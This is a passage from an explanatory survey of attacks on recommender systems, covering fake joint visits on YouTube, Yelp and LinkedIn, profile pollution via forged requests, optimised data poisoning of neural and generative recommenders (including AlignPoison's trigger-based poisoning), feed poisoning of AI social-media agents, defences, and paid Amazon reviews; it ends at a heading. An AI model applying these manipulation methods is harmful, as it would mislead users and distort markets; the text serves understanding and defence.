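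On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, each promoted restaurant appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 20 others on average. On LinkedIn, a professional networking site, a promoted person gained about 15 appearances. These numbers are smaller than YouTube's partly because there were fewer places to appear. The researchers had about 4,000 restaurants in four cities to choose from on Yelp, and about 1,200 people on LinkedIn. Yelp also suggested only restaurants in the same city. Its lists had only three entries, so a planted restaurant would have been easier to notice than one video among nine or more. Some Yelp entries never changed, and the researchers suspected that businesses had paid for them or that Yelp used other data.

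Yang and colleagues knew of no way to get these results without affecting live recommendations. They kept the tests small, reported the attacks to the companies and confirmed that the work was exempt from review by their university's ethics board. The risk to any one user was low, since the worst outcome was a few odd suggestions. But the recommended items on LinkedIn were people, and the demotion tests took real restaurants off lists where customers might have found them.

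### Hiding view counts and limiting fake visits

Exact view counts helped the attacker on YouTube estimate how many fake visits each anchor needed. Removing the counts would take away information that viewers use, so Yang and colleagues suggested showing ranges instead. In their conference slides, they give the example of a video with 3,827 views, which would display "3500+" with bands of 500 and "2000+" with bands of 2,000. In the simulation, bands of 2,000 cut the exposure the attacker gained by about 40%, about as much as hiding the counts entirely.

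The live services never tried this defence, and the simulation probably overstates its effectiveness because the simulated attacker responded to a range by picking a random number within it. A more careful attacker could presumably do better. Yang and colleagues also point to the weaker results on eBay, which hid its view counts, but eBay also discounted anonymous visits, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

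Another proposal is to limit fake visits by showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, to anyone who opens too many pages in a short time, such as more than ten in five minutes. None of the five sites did this during the tests, and the researchers did not measure how much it would help. They note that programs can solve many of these puzzles and that attackers can pay people to solve the rest, so CAPTCHAs would mainly slow the attack. A low limit would also interrupt real users, especially where many people share one internet address, as in a library.

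A site could instead give more weight to registered users and cap how much each account can add to any pair of items. The eBay test suggests that the extra weight is not enough by itself, since ten fake accounts still had some effect. A cap looks more promising, because the LinkedIn test used only five accounts, and a limit of one joint visit per account would have allowed the attacker at most five joint visits per pair.

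The remaining option is to detect fake visits, for example by looking for an obscure item that suddenly gains many joint visits with a few others. Yang and colleagues could not test this because only the companies have records of when each visit took place. There is better evidence about fake views of single videos. In 2016, Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues, in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, used a program to send fake views to their own videos on five sites. Only YouTube's public view counter filtered them out effectively, though simple changes in the program's behaviour got more of them through. YouTube's filter also rejected 2.4% of real views in one test and 10.3% in another.

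Marciel and colleagues found that YouTube kept separate view counts for separate purposes. The count of views that earned advertising money included at least 75% more fake views than the public count. A drop in the public count is therefore weak evidence that YouTube has also removed the fake views from the data behind its recommendations.

### Changing one person's history

Fake joint visits change the recommendations everyone sees beside an anchor item. An attacker can also change only one person's recommendations by altering the history that a service keeps about them. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) calls this profile pollution and distinguishes it from data poisoning because it happens after training. Clearing the false entries from the victim's history should undo it.

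In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues tested profile pollution on YouTube, Google search and Amazon. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send hidden requests to another site. If the visitor is logged in there, the site may record the requests as the visitor's own actions.

YouTube reserved at most two places beside each video for personal recommendations. With new accounts, the attack put a target video there in every test, for all 100 channels the researchers promoted. They also asked 22 volunteers with long viewing histories to watch three videos each after the attack, and 14 saw a target video all three times. When the researchers studied ten of these accounts more closely, longer histories seemed to give some protection, but one person who had watched almost 3,500 videos still saw a target about 80% of the time.

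One experiment in this study resembled the later work on joint visits. The researchers uploaded two new videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. YouTube began treating the videos as related after fewer than 70 views of each.

On Google, false searches changed the order of later results. Of 846 pages that were already on the first page of results but not at the top, 44% rose by at least one place. Of 1,290 on the second or third page, 28% reached the first. The effect lasted for at most four searches or ten minutes. Attacks on a user's long-term search history lasted longer but worked less often. They raised 17% of pages already in the top ten and brought fewer than 1% of lower-ranked pages into the top ten, even though the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page.

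On Amazon, the attack put about 78% of best-selling products on a new visitor's home page. The rate for gift cards was only 5%, apparently because Amazon favoured its own. The attack worked less well for unpopular products, which had fewer links to other products to exploit.

A site can block forged requests by accepting only those that carry a code issued on its own pages. Xing and colleagues warn that this would hurt the site's business, because the company could no longer use what people do on other sites to personalise its service.

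Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied attackers who control a Wi-Fi hotspot, router or proxy server. These attackers can alter unencrypted pages, adding code that makes the reader's browser secretly visit chosen items. Encrypting the recommendation service does not prevent this, because the altered page comes from another site. The hidden visits change each reader's history, and with enough readers they could also change the lists that everyone sees.

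The researchers tested history changes on their own accounts and used a script to make the fake joint visits, without hijacking anyone's browsing. Their results show how the services respond to fake visits, but not how many real readers an attacker could capture. They tested YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the 360 app market, a Chinese app store. For each target, they chose one anchor and checked whether the target entered the anchor's list.

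| Service | Anonymous visits: target added for everyone | Logged-in visits: target added for that account |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average across nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 360 app market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Changing one account's YouTube suggestions was about ten times as easy as changing everyone's. Likes and comments had more effect than anonymous visits. When nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in a pair, 15 of 100 target videos appeared in everyone's suggestions. Fake visits did not change Taobao's home page, which seemed to show whatever Taobao wanted to promote.

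Encrypting ordinary web pages with HTTPS would largely prevent this tampering. Zhang and colleagues also built browser extensions that blocked the hidden visits in their tests, and suggested that services look for many users at one internet address all doing the same thing.

### Later evidence and changes to the services

The anonymous tests by Zhang and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2017 experiment, though only YouTube and Yelp appear in both. On YouTube, the attack's success rate fell from more than half of the anchors to 7%, and on Yelp it fell to zero.

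The sites had not necessarily improved, because the two studies tested them differently. The YouTube anchors in the later study averaged 2.43 million views, though the seven on which the attack worked averaged only 75,700. Anchors in the earlier study had at most 10,000. The later attack also ran for one week instead of three. Zhang and colleagues thought that YouTube was detecting some of the fake visits, but they also blamed the popularity of the videos. Popularity does not protect items everywhere, since the 360 apps whose lists the attack changed averaged 14 million downloads. On Yelp, the earlier team used several accounts, while the later one visited anonymously or as a logged-in user.

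YouTube has changed its methods since these studies. Google researchers described a neural network for YouTube's personal recommendations in 2016, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. YouTube now says its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day, including likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys. A program that only opens pages would not produce most of these. But the video being watched is still the main signal for what to play next, so joint viewing may still matter. YouTube does not publish a formula that would show whether it does.

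Google has also demonstrated a way to find related videos without any viewing data. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations* compares the videos themselves, because counts of joint visits work poorly for videos that few people have watched. Fake visits also affect those videos most easily, so using this method for them would prevent the easiest attacks. It is unclear how widely YouTube uses it for this purpose.

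Fake views have continued on a large scale. Kuchhal and Li (2022), in *A View into YouTube View Fraud*, spent nine months tracking a campaign in which a free film-streaming site made its visitors watch a YouTube video before each film. The campaign involved hundreds of thousands of videos. Most of the videos whose view counts they followed gained views at first and later lost many of them, sometimes within a week, presumably because YouTube removed the fake ones. In the 2017 tests, recommendation lists responded within a day or two, so a planted suggestion could have been visible for several days before such a correction. But Kuchhal and Li measured only view counts, so their study does not show whether this happened.

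No one appears to have published a full replication of the 2017 tests on the same five sites. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, a follow-up that shares authors with the 2017 paper, used stored datasets instead of live services. The companies could run a much better test than outsiders by adding fake visits to a private copy of their records and seeing which recommendations change, without showing the results to anyone.

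## Optimised fake users against neural recommenders

The fake profiles in the MovieLens experiments followed hand-designed recipes. An attacker can instead use optimisation, in which a program searches for the ratings that would promote the target most. Most of these attacks exploit one type of recommender, and the more recent ones are aimed at neural networks.

### One optimisation inside another

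As before, D is the real data, D_M is the fake data, and h(t) is the target item's top-k exposure. The attacker's problem has two levels:

maximise h(t) over D_M, where Θ* = arg min L_rec(f_θ(D ∪ D_M))

The upper level is the attacker's goal, and the lower level is the operator's ordinary training on real and fake data together. This training produces the parameters Θ*, which h(t) depends on. The attacker also has a budget, which usually limits the number of fake users and the number of items each can rate.

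A very small recommender shows how the two levels connect. Suppose it describes each user and each item by one number, called a factor, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two. If every user's factor is 1, the predicted rating is just the item's factor, q. Training then minimises

Σ (r − q)² + q²

where the sum runs over the item's ratings r. The final q² is a regularisation term with a weight of 1. It pulls q towards zero, so that the model does not rely too much on a handful of ratings. The minimum is at q = (sum of the ratings) ÷ (number of ratings + 1).

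- Ten real ratings of 2: q = 20 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.82
- The same ten plus five fake ratings of 5: q = 45 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.81

If the item had 1,000 real ratings of 2, the same five fakes would raise q only from 1.998 to 2.013.

Here the attacker can solve the lower-level problem with one division, and the best strategy is to rate the target 5. A real recommender also learns the users' factors, so a fake user's influence on real users depends on which other items the fake user has rated. The attacker's main difficulty is choosing these filler items.

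To measure the effect of one set of fake data exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the recommender. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that this takes from a few hours to days for an online system. There are also far too many possible sets to test. In one experiment in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 60 fake users each choose 38 of 3,232 films, and the number of possible combinations has about 5,300 digits. The attacker also cannot easily improve a set step by step, because exposure changes in jumps. If a film rises from 90th place to 12th on everyone's list, its top-ten exposure is still zero.

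### Shortcuts for the attacker

Researchers first attacked models whose training is easier to analyse. In 2016, Bo Li and colleagues attacked matrix factorisation by repeatedly adjusting the fake ratings in the direction that most improved the attack. In 2018, *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* described an attack on a recommender that treats users and items as points in a network, joined by ratings. The recommender takes a random walk from a user's point, often jumping back to the start, and suggests the items the walk visits most.

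With fake users equal to 1% of real ones, that attack increased an unpopular item's exposure about 580-fold in one scenario. Such a large multiple can still mean little exposure, because unpopular items start with almost none. In a comparison with the earlier attack based on fake joint visits, the new attack raised the share of users whose lists included an unpopular item from 0.0% to 0.4%.

In 2020, three of the same researchers used influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if it had one more piece of data. The estimate is

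Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) measures how strongly the new piece of data z pulls on the model's settings, and H measures how firmly the existing data holds them in place. In the small recommender above, one fake rating of 5 pulls on q with a strength of 2 × (5 − 1.82) = 6.36, and H is 22. The estimated increase is 6.36 ÷ 22 = 0.29, close to the 0.27 that retraining would give. For five fake ratings at once, the estimate is 1.45 and the true increase only 0.99. The shortcut is therefore most reliable when the fake data is a small part of the whole.

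The next-item attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues also uses influence functions, but against recommenders that predict what a person will choose next. The attackers build a simulator from several common recommendation models, so they don't need to know which model the real service uses. A program then learns by trial and error which sequences of visits promote the target in the simulator, using influence functions to score each attempt without retraining. The attackers still need every user's full history.

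### An attack on a neural recommender

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of such attacks on neural recommenders. Its target was neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF). NeuMF multiplies user and item embeddings, as ordinary matrix factorisation does, passes a second set of embeddings through a neural network, and combines the two results into one score.

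They tested the attack offline on two MovieLens datasets, with 943 and 6,040 users, and on a dataset from the music service Last.fm. After they removed users and artists with fewer than ten interactions, the Last.fm data covered 701 users and 1,594 artists. In all three datasets, they recorded only whether a person had rated an item. The fake users' scores therefore made no difference to the recommender, only to a detector that looked at them.

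The method replaces the hard problem with an easier one in several steps:

1. It treats ratings as continuous numbers, so that small adjustments are possible.
2. It replaces exposure with a smooth measure of how far the target's score falls short of the last item on each user's list.
3. It trains a copy of the recommender, called the poison model, in the normal way. It then continues training with an added term that rewards recommending the target, until the copy resembles a recommender after a successful attack.
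4. It adds a fake user who has rated the target, and uses the poison model to predict what else this user would like. The 30 items with the highest scores become the fake user's filler items.
5. It lowers the chance of choosing those items again, then repeats the process for the next fake user. This links the target to a wider range of items.

This method is not guaranteed to find the best possible fake data, so a better attack may exist. The table shows the average share of real users who had the target item in their top ten recommendations when fake users numbered 5% of real users. The attacker knew the model and all its training data.

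| Dataset | Target items | No attack | Best earlier attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | Random | 0.25% | 0.90% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens, 943 users | Unpopular | 0% | 0.33% | 2.06% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | Random | 0.17% | 0.80% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | Unpopular | 0% | 0.34% | 0.60% |
| Last.fm | Random | 0.24% | 2.16% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm | Unpopular | 0.03% | 1.18% | 1.61% |

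Optimisation increased exposure in every row, but by very different amounts. For unpopular films in the smallest MovieLens dataset, exposure was six times as high as with the best earlier attack. For random artists on Last.fm, it was only about an eighth higher than with the best earlier attack, which chose filler items at random.

Huang and colleagues emphasise relative gains, such as a more than 50-fold increase in exposure for unpopular artists on Last.fm. In absolute terms, such an artist went from almost nobody's list to the lists of about 11 people, and the attacker needed 35 fake accounts. In every row of the table, fake accounts outnumbered the real users who gained the target in their top ten. In the smallest MovieLens dataset, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of real ones raised exposure only from 0.25% to 0.34%.

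The attack remained nearly as effective when the attacker had less data. On the larger MovieLens dataset, it reached 0.99% of users when the attacker knew all the ratings and 0.92% when the attacker knew only 30% of them. The reach of the earlier attack on matrix factorisation fell from 0.60% to 0.40%.

The researchers also tested whether fake users designed for one model would work on another. On the smallest MovieLens dataset, exposure still rose from 0.23% to 1.50%. But the two models differed only in their number of layers, and a real attacker might not know whether the service uses a neural network at all.

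### Fake users that work on other models

Xie and colleagues tested that harder case in April 2026. Attackers usually optimise their fake data against a single surrogate model, so the data can exploit quirks that other models do not share. In one test, an established attack called RevAdv increased exposure by 32% on the surrogate, but by only 16% to 22% on three other models.

Their method, SharpAP, adds a third level to the problem:

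minimise over D_M the largest value of L_atk(Θ* + Δ) for any small Δ, where Θ* is again the result of training on D and D_M

L_atk is low when the attack works well, and Δ is a small change to the surrogate's parameters. In each round, the program trains the surrogate, shifts its parameters in the direction that weakens the attack most, and improves the fake data against the shifted model. Fake data that still works after the worst nearby change should also be less sensitive to differences between models. The extra step adds little computing time.

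The researchers added fake users equal to 1% of real ones and tested the attack on five models. A user counted as reached if any of five target items appeared in the top 20, so the percentages are not comparable with Huang's. On a MovieLens dataset of 6,014 users, they optimised the fake data on a matrix factorisation model called WRMF. These are three of the results:

| Model under attack | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
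|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR, trained to rank pairs of items | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN, a graph neural network | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |

SharpAP helped more on the unfamiliar models than on the surrogate, as intended. The 60 fake accounts reached about 84 more real users on BPR and about 135 more on LightGCN.

The same method achieved much less on a dataset of Amazon book reviews with 52,643 users and 91,599 books. With the best combination of attack and target model, 526 fake accounts reached about 48 additional users. A promoted book is much less likely to reach a list when so many books compete for its 20 places.

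The paper gives a mathematical argument for why the attack should transfer, but the argument assumes that the victim's parameters are close to the surrogate's. That is doubtful for embeddings, since rotating all of a model's embeddings together leaves its predictions unchanged. Two models could therefore make identical recommendations with very different parameters. The tests on five models are better evidence that the attack transfers.

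### Recommenders that generate the next item

Some newer recommenders work more like language models. They give each item a short code of several tokens, then generate the next item's code one token at a time, based on the codes in the user's history. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied data poisoning against these generative recommenders. Some of the authors work at Meta, which funded the research.

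The attack promotes the target only to people who have just interacted with a chosen popular item, the trigger. For example, a seller of metal clamps might want them to appear after someone looks at a well-known measuring tool. The attacker cannot see the model or real users' histories, but can see the catalogue, send histories to the recommender and read its suggestions, and add some fake histories to the training data.

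Every fake history ends with the trigger followed by the target, and the attacker chooses the items that come before. These earlier items were more effective when they were common, so that real users' histories often resembled the fake ones, and when the model already tended to suggest the trigger after them. AlignPoison estimates both properties from the recommender's outputs, then uses the most promising sequences of earlier items in a larger share of the fake histories.

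With fake histories making up 0.5% of the training data, the chance of seeing the target in the top ten after the trigger rose by these amounts:

| Dataset | Best adapted earlier attack | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 22.7 points | 36.7 points |
| Amazon office products | 15.0 points | 21.5 points |
| MicroLens short videos | 11.3 points | 23.2 points |

These figures are far higher than those for ordinary recommenders, mainly because they cover only histories that end with the trigger. If 1% of a shop's visitors had just looked at the measuring tool, an increase of 36.7 percentage points among them would be about 0.37 points across all visitors. But those visitors may be the ones a seller wants to reach.

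Most of the effect comes from the trigger. In a preliminary test on the industrial products, with 1% fake histories, placing random items before the target raised the target's exposure by 0.1 points. Inserting the trigger just before the target raised the gain to 43.3 points, and using AlignPoison to choose the earlier items raised it to 52.4. An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage without AlignPoison's method of choosing those items.

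Recommendations for histories without a trigger stayed about as accurate as before on the Amazon data and became slightly less accurate on MicroLens. As with the MovieLens attacks, an operator monitoring overall accuracy would have little warning of the attack. All the tests used stored public datasets and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so they do not show how a large commercial system would respond.

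### AI agents that read a feed

People have begun to let AI agents manage their social media accounts. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) examined whether an attacker could gradually take over the feed that such an agent reads. The attacker adds posts instead of fake users, and the attack does not require the operator to retrain anything, so it is closer to corpus poisoning than to the data poisoning described so far.

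The researchers used a simulated social network called OASIS. In their version, its recommender scores a post by

(similarity to the user's profile) × (1 + average similarity to the last five posts the user liked)

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.80 to the recently liked posts. Its score is 0.80 × 1.80 = 1.44. A planted post has a similarity of only 0.75 to the profile but 0.95 to the recently liked posts, because the agent has liked other planted posts. Its score is 0.75 × 1.95 ≈ 1.46, so it ranks above the ordinary post.

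The attacker prepares five stages of posts and publishes them all at once. Posts in the first stage closely match the user's public biography, and each later stage moves a little further from it while staying similar to the stage before. As the agent likes posts from one stage, the recommender raises the scores of posts in the next.

The tests used 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. Six language models each played the agent and saw ten posts per round for 400 rounds. On average, posts from the last stage first filled half the feed between rounds 179 and 247, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed even though their similarity to the profile was too low to qualify on its own. A similar pattern appeared with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

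The attack worked even though the GPT-5.4-nano agents liked most kinds of planted post slightly less often than ordinary ones. Much of its effect came from the scoring formula. When the researchers gave past likes less weight, planted posts from the later stages took longer to appear. An operator could also reduce this weight, but the feed would then respond less to what people like.

The simulation probably made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. The recommender dropped each post once the agent had liked it, and no new posts arrived, so the supply of relevant ordinary posts shrank as the rounds went on. The researchers also left out the age and popularity of posts. They measured what the agent saw and liked, not whether the posts led it to do anything harmful.

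### How much would a real attacker know?

Most of this research is offline, although there have been a few live tests, such as the fake visits to YouTube. Researchers add fake users to a stored dataset, train a model once and measure the effect. A real service keeps receiving genuine data, may combine several models, and can block suspicious accounts before it trains on their ratings. The attacker may also not know when the service will next train its model.

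Researchers usually justify assuming that an attacker has full knowledge by noting that ratings are often public. Huang and colleagues point to Amazon and Yelp, where a program could collect them. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, tested how useful this would be to an attacker. They simulated a crawler that visits user and item pages on seven datasets, each with between 943 and 480,188 users. Because collecting pages takes time and sites block programs that request too many, the crawler stopped after 0.5% of the pages in the attack tests.

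On the small datasets, a crawler that prioritised the best-connected pages usually discovered more than 60% of the network after visiting between 1% and 10% of the pages. On a small site, an attacker may therefore be able to collect the 30% of ratings that Huang's attack needed. But such a crawl favours popular items and active users, so it may be less useful than an even sample.

The researchers then built fake profiles from the crawled data, equal in number to 5% of users. On FilmTrust, the dataset with the fewest ratings, almost all the attacks put the target in many users' top ten. On the largest datasets, every attack based on crawled data failed. The attacks also failed on BookCrossing, which has 1,891 readers and 17,631 books. They raised the target's average predicted rating there by about one point, which was not enough to put it in the top ten.

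This study tested only hand-designed profiles on a nearest-neighbour recommender, so it does not refute the results for optimised attacks. Optimised profiles might make better use of the same crawled data. The study does raise doubts about the datasets in the other studies. Huang and colleagues suggest that Last.fm was the easiest to attack because its data was sparse, but their filtered version contained about 3.3% of all possible user-artist pairs. The attacks achieved little on BookCrossing, which contained only 0.28% of possible pairs, or on the Amazon book data in the SharpAP tests, which contained about 0.06%.

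The objection therefore seems strongest for large services with huge catalogues, and weaker for small sites with public ratings. It also applies less to AlignPoison, which needs no existing user data, although the attacker must be able to send the recommender invented histories. With MicroLens, 100 queries worked almost as well as an unlimited number, so a daily limit on queries might not prevent the attack.

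### Detection and adversarial training

Huang and colleagues tested their attack against a detector that examines how each user's ratings differ from other people's, then looks for an item that many suspicious users have rated highly. They trained the detector on 300 real users and 300 fake ones made by the same attack. This favours the defender, who would not normally have examples of the attack's fake users.

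With fake users equal to 5% of real ones in the smallest MovieLens dataset, the detector caught 77% of the fakes. Exposure fell from 1.51% to 0.67%, which removed about two-thirds of the attack's gain. With 1% fake users, the detector removed about four-fifths of the gain. But it also flagged about 13% of real users, so in the larger attack the operator would have discarded the ratings of about 122 real people to remove 36 fake accounts. Against earlier, simpler attacks, the same type of detector caught more than 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of real users.

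Adversarial training keeps everyone's ratings. One version adds the defender's own fake users to the training data. Another shifts the embeddings slightly during training, in directions that damage the predictions. Xie and colleagues tested an example of each, called APT and PamaCF, along with a detector based on principal component analysis like Mehta's. The table shows the share of users with a target item in their top ten under RevAdv with SharpAP:

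| Model under attack | No defence | Detector | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| LightGCN | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

PamaCF did best on both models, though it cut exposure by less than a fifth. But other figures in the paper suggest that about 1.1% of BPR users and 1.5% of LightGCN users would have seen a target without any attack. If so, PamaCF removed between 40% and 50% of the exposure the attack added, while APT removed over a third of it on BPR and hardly any on LightGCN.

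The comparison covers only the target items' exposure, so it does not show how much the defences reduce recommendation accuracy for ordinary users. An operator would need that figure before choosing a defence, since adversarial training affects everyone's recommendations even when nobody is attacking.

Detection was least effective against AlignPoison. Zhang and colleagues used a fraud detector from 2015, set to wrongly flag 1% of real users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of fake users, no better than flagging users at random. But the detector was not designed for this attack, in which every fake history ends with the same two items in the same order. A check for pairs that suddenly become common might do better, though the researchers did not test one.

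## Paid reviews and fake clicks in online marketplaces

Attacks on stored datasets show what manipulation could achieve, but not how often people try it. Online marketplaces offer better evidence of that because sellers profit directly from ranking higher and some openly recruit helpers.

A false review can mislead the shopper who reads it, and it can also raise the ratings, review counts and sales that a marketplace's software may use to rank and recommend products. The effect on ranking reaches even shoppers who never open the reviews. A fake click can only affect rankings and recommendations, since shoppers don't see it.

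### Buying five-star reviews on Facebook

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A group member buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer buys the product, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".

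From March to October 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. They estimated in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work* that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used such groups in the past year. That number is doubtful because the groups would produce about 4.8 million requests a year at the observed rate, so 4.5 million looks more like a count of posts than of sellers. According to the working paper, the same sellers also appear in several groups.

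Research assistants scrolled through the groups and picked posts regardless of product type. They searched Amazon with the keywords in each post until they found the product, and noted when the seller first and last asked for reviews. They identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers tracked these products' reviews, prices, search positions and sales ranks, and collected daily reviews for 2,714 competing products.

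Earlier studies mostly had to infer from suspicious patterns which reviews were fake. Here, the sellers' own posts showed which products they were buying reviews for. But because the researchers found these products through the groups, they can't estimate from their sample what share of all Amazon products have bought reviews.

Most of the products were not struggling when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competitors, although earlier fake reviews may have raised it. Half had at least 45 reviews, and only 94 products had been on Amazon for less than a month. Almost none came from well-known brands.

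The researchers also worked out how many extra genuine sales would pay for one fake review. If the seller pays no commission to the reviewer and Amazon takes 8% of each sale, the number is

Q = (1.175 − m) ÷ (m − 0.08)

where m is the seller's margin, the share of the price left after production costs. The top line is the cost of one fake review as a share of the price, including the product, sales tax and fees. The bottom line is the profit on one genuine sale. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, m is 0.4 and Q is about 2.4. If it costs $20 to make, m is 0.2 and Q is about 8.1. Fake reviews therefore pay off soonest for products that are cheap to make relative to their price. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment.

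It also suggests why sellers might rarely use paid reviews to demote a rival's product. The attacker would have to pay full price for the product, and the lost sales might go to any of the rival's competitors.

### Effects on ratings, search position and sales

The table shows how the products changed after their sellers started recruiting, relative to the eight weeks before, using the competing products as a comparison. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. Lower numbers are better for sales rank and search position.

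| Measure | First two weeks | Next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (not statistically significant) |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales rank number | −23% | −22% |
| Search position number | −34% | −35% |

The boost to ratings faded quickly, but the products kept their better search positions. Estimated weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, though the paid reviewers made some of those purchases. Many sellers also cut prices slightly and bought more advertising at the same time, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reviews.

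For a better estimate, the researchers made use of Amazon's deletion of far more reviews than normal in mid-March 2020. Sellers who began recruiting around that time gained few or no extra reviews, so the researchers used their 74 products as a comparison group for 1,307 others. After recruiting began, the sales rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22%, which means their sales fell. For the others, it dropped by about 16%, leaving it about 31% lower than if they had followed the comparison group. The paper reports the effect as 45.5%, which is the same gap measured as a share of the smaller number.

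The comparison group was small, and its products tended to be older and have more reviews. The researchers reduced these differences by matching similar products. The gap disappeared when they tested false purge dates four weeks earlier or later, which supports their explanation. Sellers in both groups recruited paid reviewers, whose own purchases should largely cancel out if the two groups attracted similar numbers of them.

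This estimate combines the reviews' effect on readers with their effect on search ranking. Some shoppers may have trusted the reviews, while others may have seen the product only because it had moved up the search results. After recruiting stopped, sales fell, but search positions hardly worsened even after two months. He and colleagues infer that the products lost sales because of lower ratings and more one-star reviews, not because fewer people saw them, which suggests that shoppers respond to the reviews themselves.

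The evidence for a separate effect on ranking is weaker. Search positions clearly improved, but the researchers did not use the March purge to test why. Advertising, lower prices and the paid reviewers' purchases could all have contributed.

### Did shoppers get worse products?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless or even useful. A good new product may sell badly because it has no reviews, and a few paid reviews could help it attract its first buyers, much as advertising would. If this argument is right, later buyers should be satisfied with the product.

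The Amazon data mostly contradicts this. The share of one-star reviews rose considerably once recruiting stopped. Among products listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Part of the increase occurred because paid five-star reviews stopped arriving, which left bad reviews as a larger share of the total. But average ratings also fell below their level around the start of recruiting, which the loss of paid reviews can't explain.

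The low ratings are indirect evidence of harm. Some buyers may have given one star to correct a rating they thought was too high, not because the product was useless. He et al. argue that even these buyers probably paid too much or missed a better alternative.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers recruited reviewers. The deletions seem well targeted, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars and the remaining ones 4.24. But no one outside Amazon knows how many of the deleted reviews were fake, or how many fakes remained.

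Amazon was also slow to delete the reviews. Half of the deleted reviews had been online for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so most sellers had probably gained what they wanted before Amazon acted. Because search positions stayed high afterwards, the researchers suggest that Amazon could also rank offending products lower in its search results, so that sellers would lose the ranking benefit as well as the reviews.

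### What companies report removing

The companies' own figures are much larger, but they mostly count attempts. Amazon (2024) reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. It later reported more than 275 million for 2024 and, less precisely, "hundreds of millions" for 2025. Amazon blocked these reviews before they appeared, so they misled no readers and presumably had no effect on rankings. It did not report how many fake reviews it missed.

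Tripadvisor, a travel review site, identified 2.7 million fake reviews among 31.1 million submissions in 2024, or between 8% and 9%, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. That was more than twice the number it detected in 2022. The increase may not reflect more fraud, since a company vice president said that its detection system was improving and its policy on fake reviews had become stricter.

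Tripadvisor (2025) attributed 54% of the fraud to "review boosting", in which owners, employees or other people connected to a business post praise for it. It also linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes that reward staff for positive reviews. Some of these reviews may have come from real guests at the urging of staff, so whether they count as fake depends on the company's definition.

Yelp's figures are even harder to interpret. Of about 21 million reviews contributed in 2024, Yelp said its software recommended 78% and did not recommend 18%, while its staff removed 3%. The software chooses reviews that it considers helpful as well as reliable, so some of the 18% are genuine, and counting them all as fraud would greatly overstate the problem.

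Yelp's account closures vary too much from year to year to serve as a measure of fraud. The company closed more than 77,400 accounts in 2022, according to Localogy's *Yelp Exposes Investment in Platform Trust & Safety*, and over 551,200 in 2024, according to Yelp (2025). The number of dishonest users is unlikely to have grown sevenfold in two years. In its 2025 report, Yelp said closures had more than doubled again and it had filtered out nearly half a million reviews it suspected AI had written. Honest customers might also use AI to write reviews, so that figure doesn't count only fakes.

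Removals can rise while fraud falls. Suppose a site receives 100,000 fake reviews in one year and catches half of them. The next year it receives 80,000, but a better detector catches 80%. Removals rise from 50,000 to 64,000, although fraud has fallen by a fifth and the number of fakes that get through has dropped from 50,000 to 16,000. If the site also removes 1% of 900,000 genuine reviews by mistake, the removal total includes another 9,000 reviews that were never fake. Blocked sellers who try again can inflate the total further.

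A company could estimate how common fake reviews are by having investigators closely examine a random sample of all reviews, including those its software accepted. The investigators would probably still miss some paid reviews by real buyers.

### Detecting fake clicks on Taobao

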